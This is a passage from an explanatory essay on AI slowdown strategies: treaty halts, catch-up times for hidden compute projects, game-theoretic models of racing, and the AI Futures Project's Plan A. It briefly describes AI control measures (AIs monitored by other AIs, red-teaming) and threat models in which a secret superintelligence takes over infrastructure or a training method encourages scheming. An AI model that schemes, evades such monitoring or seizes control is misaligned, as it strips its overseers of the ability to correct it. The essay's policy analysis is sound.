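The rate itself is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a fall of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from three to 60 times a year. The same calculation then gives very different answers:

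| Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up time with 10% of leader's compute | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40 months | 80 months |
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

Which column matters depends on how many chips a country can hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. If the leader had 100,000 H100s when it paused, a project with 10% of that would probably be caught, while one with 1% might not. A project with 100 chips would be easier to hide but would need almost seven years at the 8-month rate.

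If the leader stopped at a safe level, a secret project that reached the same level would be safe too, and would become dangerous only as it went further. The catch-up time is therefore the earliest that the project could start to exceed the leader's level.

A halt might also slow algorithmic progress. Carlsmith expects it to if fewer people work on AI capabilities and have less compute for experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides another reason. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with compute: the move from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this pattern holds, part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms came from the growth in compute, and a small hidden project would gain less from new ideas than the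 historical rate implies. But the finding rests partly on extrapolation and covers only the first stage of training language models, so newer methods may behave differently.

Automated research could push the rate the other way. The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. This assumption is harder to make after OpenAI's report of a working research "intern" in September 2026. A treaty signed now might need to police how people use models as well as how they train them. Barnett explains that policing use is much harder because running a frontier model takes only a few chips, while training one may take 10,000 to 100,000. A country also can't prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a model.

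A long halt depends mostly on the ban on research. If the ban failed and the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, the treaty would have to lower its $10^{24}$ FLOP limit at the same pace to block the same capabilities. After a little over four years, the limit would be $10^{22}$ FLOP, which 16 chips can reach in a week. Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

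Carlsmith doubts that rival countries could verify such restrictions. He points out that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years in violation of a treaty that had no effective inspections. Surveillance thorough enough to catch every secret AI project would also be frightening. He guesses that a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer. He considers secret research a serious and possibly fatal problem for a halt of several decades.

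The risk that the halt collapses is a particular problem for the enhancement plan. An extra three years of ordinary alignment research is useful even if the halt then collapses. But if it collapses ten years after the first enhanced embryos, the children who were meant to become researchers will still be in primary school.

Destroying the hardware could provide more time. In the July discussion, one commenter proposed dismantling chip factories and the machines that supply them, and estimated that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI Futures Project's scenario, thought this might be as good as the group's own plan, but he worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much bigger advantage if nobody else had any. Scher and colleagues considered a similar measure and decided that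 the extra safety wasn't clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI.

### The cost of waiting

Even if a halt held perfectly, people would keep dying of things that a safe superintelligence might prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) uses this point to argue for speed. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Waiting makes sense while the surgeon is quickly getting better, but the patient could die in any year of waiting. As Carlsmith summarizes the results, people alive today generally gain from a delay of a few years at most, even if the risk from superintelligence starts out very high, because the benefit of waiting depends on how quickly that risk falls.

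A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the chance that superintelligence built now would kill everyone, $m$ the chance of dying from something else during a year's wait, and $d$ the amount by which the wait reduces $p$. Waiting improves the odds of survival if

$$d > \frac{m(1-p)}{1-m}$$

Carlsmith puts $m$, the yearly risk of death, at about 0.75% for an average person, since roughly 60 million of 8 billion people die each year. For civilization as a whole he uses 0.1%, to cover threats to humanity's survival other than AI. He concludes that another year of delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. He thinks alignment research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death at 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high.

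The same formula applies to a 30-year halt if $m$ covers the whole period. If the risk from superintelligence is 30% today, the halt would have to lower it to about 12% to be worthwhile for the average living person, but only to 28% to be worthwhile for civilization. Most of the disagreement about long halts is therefore about how much future generations count. Carlsmith gives them a lot of weight. Bostrom deliberately left them out, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that a full judgment would need to include other factors.

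Both figures are based on the assumptions that the halt holds and that other dangers stay constant. Carlsmith's biggest doubt is about the second assumption, because existing AI may make biological attacks easier during the halt.

### Whether enhanced researchers would be safer

The plan also assumes that enhanced people would be more trustworthy than AI. Having human motives does give them an advantage over a system whose motives nobody understands. But Carlsmith points out that two standard arguments for fearing AI also apply to people. Power is useful for almost any goal, so very capable people may seek it too. And if a small difference in values could make an AI's use of great power disastrous, the differences between humans could matter in the same way.

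In the AI Futures Project discussion, Kokotajlo worried that enhanced children might grow up and race to build superintelligence, getting there sooner because they are smarter, and that brain implants might make their users slightly insane. A commenter replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop such a race. The commenter argued that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations (45 points) lower, people might never notice the danger of superintelligence, so raising IQ by the same amount should help. Kokotajlo answered that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent, and they are racing. He agreed that perfectly intelligent people would see the danger, but thought it very unclear whether a modest boost would help.

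The commenter and Kokotajlo were partly talking about different things. The commenter meant a smarter world, which Kokotajlo thought almost impossible within 30 years, while Kokotajlo meant a few gifted children. MIRI's plan needs only the small group, so the commenter's thought experiment does little to support it. The plan depends on those few researchers being wise as well as clever, and on everyone else listening when they say a design isn't safe.

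### Alignment research during a halt

MIRI's leaders have said that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, although Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has supported some work on understanding the inside of AI systems. MIRI's treaty team seems to expect more from alignment research, since one of its conditions for lifting the halt is that the field succeeds.

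Carlsmith argues that dropping alignment research in favor of a halt makes sense only for someone confident that humanity can survive only through a ban lasting decades, and he sees no basis for that confidence. If governments never agree to a halt, or a halt breaks down after five years, developers will have to rely on whatever alignment methods exist by then. Even enhanced researchers would probably have to work on real AI systems eventually. He would therefore use a halt mainly for alignment research, much of it automated, so the rules would have to leave enough chips and sufficiently capable models available for that work.

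## Slowing down by agreement and holding AI at expert level

A third strategy borrows from the other two. Governments would agree to slow AI development, let it continue to about the level of top human experts, and hold it there while AIs at that level do most of the remaining alignment research. They would allow more capable AI only once that research had gone well enough. Carlsmith favors something close to this, with reservations, and the AI Futures Project has worked out a version in detail. The strategy depends above all on whether rival countries can make and keep such an agreement.

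### Approving each step

Carlsmith prefers rules that apply again at every new level of capability, like the "responsible scaling policies" in which some companies tie stronger safeguards to more capable models. Before each step, a developer would have to show that the step was safe enough, and a regulator would then approve it, which Carlsmith calls green-lighting. He thinks it is misleading to picture a pause as a single event, as people often do. In that picture, development stops, researchers make what progress they can, and the race resumes as before when the pause breaks down.

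What counts as safe enough could change. If unapproved projects are catching up, another year of waiting may be more dangerous than letting a careful developer go ahead on weaker evidence. (This flexibility has an obvious cost, since a developer in a hurry has every reason to exaggerate how close the others are.)

A regime that only forbids things is simpler, and Carlsmith concedes that it may be the only workable kind at first. But he thinks countries are less likely to join an agreement that has no plan for ever moving forward.

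### Slowing down alone

A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead" by spending its head start on safety. With a six-month lead, it can do up to six months of extra safety work without falling behind. Any developer can also drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research that others can use. A developer can do either without anyone else's consent. But when everyone races to get ahead, the leader might not have much of a lead, and if a cautious company drops out, the remaining companies still pose a danger.

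Restraining several developers at once is easiest within one country, because rival countries have no comparable government body above them. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about domestic restraint. Companies could keep competing and keep their secrets from one another, but each would submit a safety case to a government body before taking a dangerous step. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly certifies aircraft without building any. Carlsmith thinks AI safety cases should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power and commercial flight, which is far more than AI companies have to provide now.

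### Why two rivals might both go slowly

Carlsmith gives an example in which countries that could race to build superintelligence are not in a prisoner's dilemma, though many people assume they are. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In Carlsmith's example, if your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the order. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the two.

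Carlsmith doesn't put values on these outcomes, so the following ones are purely illustrative. Let extinction be worth 0, your own order 1, and the rival's order $v$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Going slowly together leads, if people survive, to a world worth halfway between the two orders. If the rival goes slowly, your choices are worth

$$\text{going slowly: } 0.9 \times \frac{1+v}{2} = 0.45(1+v) \qquad \text{rushing: } 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

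Going slowly is better whenever $v$ is above 1/9. You can dislike the rival's order a great deal and still prefer to wait.

If the rival rushes, waiting leaves you with only $0.4v$, because the rival builds first. Rushing gives you some chance of getting 0.5 instead, which is always more than $0.4v$, so you rush. With $v$ at 0.5, and an even chance of winning if both rush, your payoffs are:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
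|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the rival sees things the same way, this is a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but if one runs off after a hare, the other goes hungry. Each wants to do whatever the other does, so both "everyone waits" and "everyone rushes" are stable. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice if the chance that the rival will wait is above about 46%. If $v$ is only 0.2, that threshold rises to 84%. Each side's choice therefore depends heavily on what it expects the other to do, and Carlsmith warns that a country that treats its rival's defection as certain may help cause it.

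Kokotajlo described something similar in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026. His group has run about 100 role-playing exercises on the race to superintelligence. In one of them, the AIs at several companies warned widely that they probably couldn't align their successors, and recommended a pause. The players acting as chief executives continued because they expected their rivals to.

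The situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if each side thinks the other's order is nearly as bad as extinction, with $v$ below 1/9. This can also happen if slowing down adds little safety. If going slowly reduced the risk only to 40%, waiting would make sense only for $v$ above 2/3. A country's willingness to wait should therefore depend partly on how well people use the extra time. But the example may be too pessimistic about the case where a rival rushes. If a failure by either country would kill everyone, joining the race adds to the danger, so staying out may be best even when the rival is racing.

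The model fails more seriously when one side doesn't believe in the risk. A government that thinks superintelligence is safe will rush whatever the other side does, and won't want an agreement. Carlsmith considers this worse than a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would at least want an agreement.

### Reviewing a rival's secrets

Even two countries that want to cooperate would have trouble with green-lighting. An American developer's safety case may depend on details of its algorithms. If Chinese experts sit on the international body that reviews the case, or if some of the staff might secretly work for China, the US government will assume that the details leak immediately. A leak would erode the American lead and, by helping any secret project, shorten the time the agreement could hold.

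Carlsmith sees no easy way around this. Countries could share all their research, but the leader would have to give up any advantage its algorithms provide. They could drop green-lighting and forbid everything. Perhaps AI systems could one day check a safety case without revealing its contents, or the parties could find reviewers both sides trust. A dominant country could also impose restraint on its rivals while keeping its own secrets, but it would then hold a frightening amount of power.

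### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls "Plan A", and would have countries share nearly everything. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

Plan A has four principles:

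- Countries buy time by banning intelligence explosions, in which AIs speed up AI research so much that capabilities race ahead of everything else.
- Companies publish what happens in their research data centers, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centers that serve customers stay private.
- Other companies and countries catch up with the frontier, so that no single project gets an overwhelming lead.
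- Progress stays reversible. If the deal collapses, governments destroy the computing power that companies have added since it began, and any new race starts from roughly the old position.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee explains the appeal of having AI companies publish all their research. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR's staff had to explain in advance how each fact they wanted to publish bore on misalignment. They couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail, and for months only a few of them could see and discuss all the answers. If the research were public, outsiders could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about and check for themselves whether companies followed the rules. But the employee says this would be very hard to achieve, because it would wipe out enormously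 valuable company secrets and much of the American lead over China.

Verification starts with the chips, as in MIRI's draft treaty, and sales records help to trace those already in use. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, gives the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would move these chips to data centers that the other could audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours, the first batch would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Each country would regulate its own companies in full view of the others, with no global regulator.

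To make the progress reversible, each government would get a kill switch for its rival's new chips, or companies would build their new data centers in third countries. The United States might build its data centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without bloodshed and, the group hopes, without starting a world war.

From the early 2030s, the two countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would stop at "top-expert-dominating AI", which does what human experts do, faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo thinks AI at this level is weak enough for people to control with fairly ordinary methods but strong enough to transform the economy. Even with this slowdown, only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37, and governments have to cap economic growth at one doubling a year.

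The alignment work then goes in stages:

1. People keep the AIs under tight control, whether or not the AIs are trustworthy. Data connections are too slow for anyone to copy a model out in less than decades, AIs from other companies and countries monitor each system, and teams of attackers keep testing the defenses.
2. Researchers use interpretability, better data and redesigned training to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though without a guarantee for every situation.
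3. Vast numbers of these AIs do alignment research.
4. With their help, researchers develop systems that people can understand much more deeply, or even prove safe.

If the last stage fails, the pause can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years.

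This approach is the alignment MVP with more time and better safeguards. The confident errors that Bowkis and colleagues described could still occur, but people would have years to look for them. Under Plan A, those people would include competitors with a strong incentive to find them.

The scenario gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of adoption. Even if it is adopted, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, so his figures imply that Plan A would lower the risk by at least 35 percentage points. Raising the chance of adoption from 10% to 15% would then cut the overall risk by nearly 2 percentage points. These are one forecaster's guesses, but they show why someone might work hard on a plan that probably won't be adopted.

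### Why not shut everything down

The scenario also includes "Plan S", in which governments shut down AI development altogether. Kokotajlo mainly objects that the shutdown would eventually collapse and the race would resume at full speed. Alexander points to arms control, where the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, with the last expiring in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an agreement is likely to fail within a few decades, its members should get what they need from it before then.

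Secret projects are another reason to continue AI development. Under Plan A, governments can adjust the speed of the public projects to stay ahead of a hidden one, while under Plan S a hidden project gains on everyone. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. That is much longer than the catch-up times in the previous section. At the eight-month halving rate, a project with 1.5% of a paused leader's compute would match the leader in about four years. The group's estimate is for a harder goal than matching the leader, but it probably also depends on Plan A's efforts to slow the discovery of better algorithms.

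Those efforts may be the plan's weakest part. In the July AI Futures Project discussion, one commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a method that makes its model slightly smarter. American regulators, who have a staff of 200 and other complaints to handle, take weeks to respond. By then, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later there are signs that it encourages scheming, but the president is busy. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and had much more faith in governments' ability to control chips and factories.

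Tom Davidson has proposed a variant that deals with this by stopping new data centers while letting algorithms improve. If the deal collapsed, companies would still need years to build more computing power. Kokotajlo calls the variant very reasonable but prefers his own, partly because governments can destroy a data center but nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than bigger versions of familiar ones. Plentiful computing power would also let developers use a safe method that was ten times less efficient.

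The same commenter argued that Plan A's growth also creates a risk, because a secret superintelligence would find huge data centers and a robot economy it could take over, whereas after a full shutdown it would have to build them where spies could see. Kokotajlo has said he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable.

### Would the two countries sign?

The most developed criticism, from the post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that Plan A has no rules for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they reach a deal. The post objects that international agreements exist to replace this sort of bargaining, and that governments would hesitate to give a rival the power to cripple their economy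 without knowing what would happen before it came to that.

The scenario's side replied that even an agreement with so little structure would improve on the present situation, and that the group would welcome a better design. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, while no instrument gives a comparable warning of a dangerous AI project. Governments would have to rely on experts, who are notorious for disagreeing, and a country whose economy relied less on AI chips might trigger the destruction just to gain an advantage. The critic's argument seems stronger, because a kill switch that either side can use for other purposes is itself a new danger.

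It's also unclear whether both countries would want the deal at the same time. In the scenario, China joins because it is losing. The critic notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI is fatal. The reply was that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. But the trailing country wants a deal partly because it would help it catch up, and the leader may refuse for the same reason. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

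Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that this would slow Chinese progress too, because it relies heavily on American progress.

### Who would hold the power

Carlsmith worries that arrangements other than the entente could also concentrate power. Rival countries have no neutral party to approve AI systems, so the job tends to fall to a single joint project or to one country with overwhelming military strength. Whoever enforces the rules must also be strong enough to overcome huge commercial and military incentives to break them. He suggests spreading oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date, but he doesn't think this fully resolves the worry.

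He also thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that restraint could help authoritarian states. An agreement could in principle freeze every country in its current position, but in practice democracies might regulate themselves while other countries didn't, or a slowdown might give authoritarian governments time and information to catch up. At worst, one of those governments could gain permanent military and economic dominance.

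Kokotajlo denies that Plan A would make a dictatorship more likely. He argues that during an intelligence explosion, a company or government with a six-month lead could end up with an army of superintelligences that nobody could keep in check. Without an intelligence explosion, six months would be an ordinary lead. Publishing the research would also make it much harder to build secret loyalties into AI systems. This is a strong argument when Plan A is compared with an unrestrained race, though he allows that Plan S might concentrate power even less.

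His argument does less to answer the concern about surveillance. In an economy that runs on AI, monitoring data centers would give governments physical access to most of what people ask AIs to do. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A sets aside the equivalent of at most 100,000 H100 chips worldwide for consumer services guaranteed to keep no records. The cap for services that keep records is a million times higher. The reply was that Plan A would still work if much more compute were set aside for services without records, and that the alternatives, apart from Plan S, are worse. But the governments running the system would decide how much to set aside, and a commenter pointed out that they would have every reason to eliminate that share.

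### What companies and governments had done by December 2026

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, a decision that critics cited in a November statement reported by *The Next Web*. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company would expect to slow or temporarily pause if there were reliable ways to verify a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier did the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported this as a call for an industrywide pause, but Favaro and Clark asked only that the world have the option. They argue that if one company stopped alone, it would mostly change who was in front.

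Anthropic has offered to pause if it can verify that the others are pausing too. In a stag hunt, that is a reasonable position for a player who doubts the others will cooperate, but the offer changes little until there is a way to check. Favaro and Clark promise research on verification, and warn that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. They add that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Plan A's critics found that it lacked much the same rules.

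OpenAI's chief scientist went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that OpenAI would withhold further scaling "as needed", but he announced no pause and gave no threshold. He also wrote that OpenAI directs its research toward self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, even though he doesn't think accelerating greatly is the right collective choice. So far, the company's restraint has been limited to measures like its two-week stop to one kind of training after the July breach.

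Governments have mostly issued declarations. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *The Next Web*. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Two weeks later, according to *Al Jazeera*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

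The United States and China have an official dialogue on AI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use it to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. The two governments could do both before either agrees to slow down.
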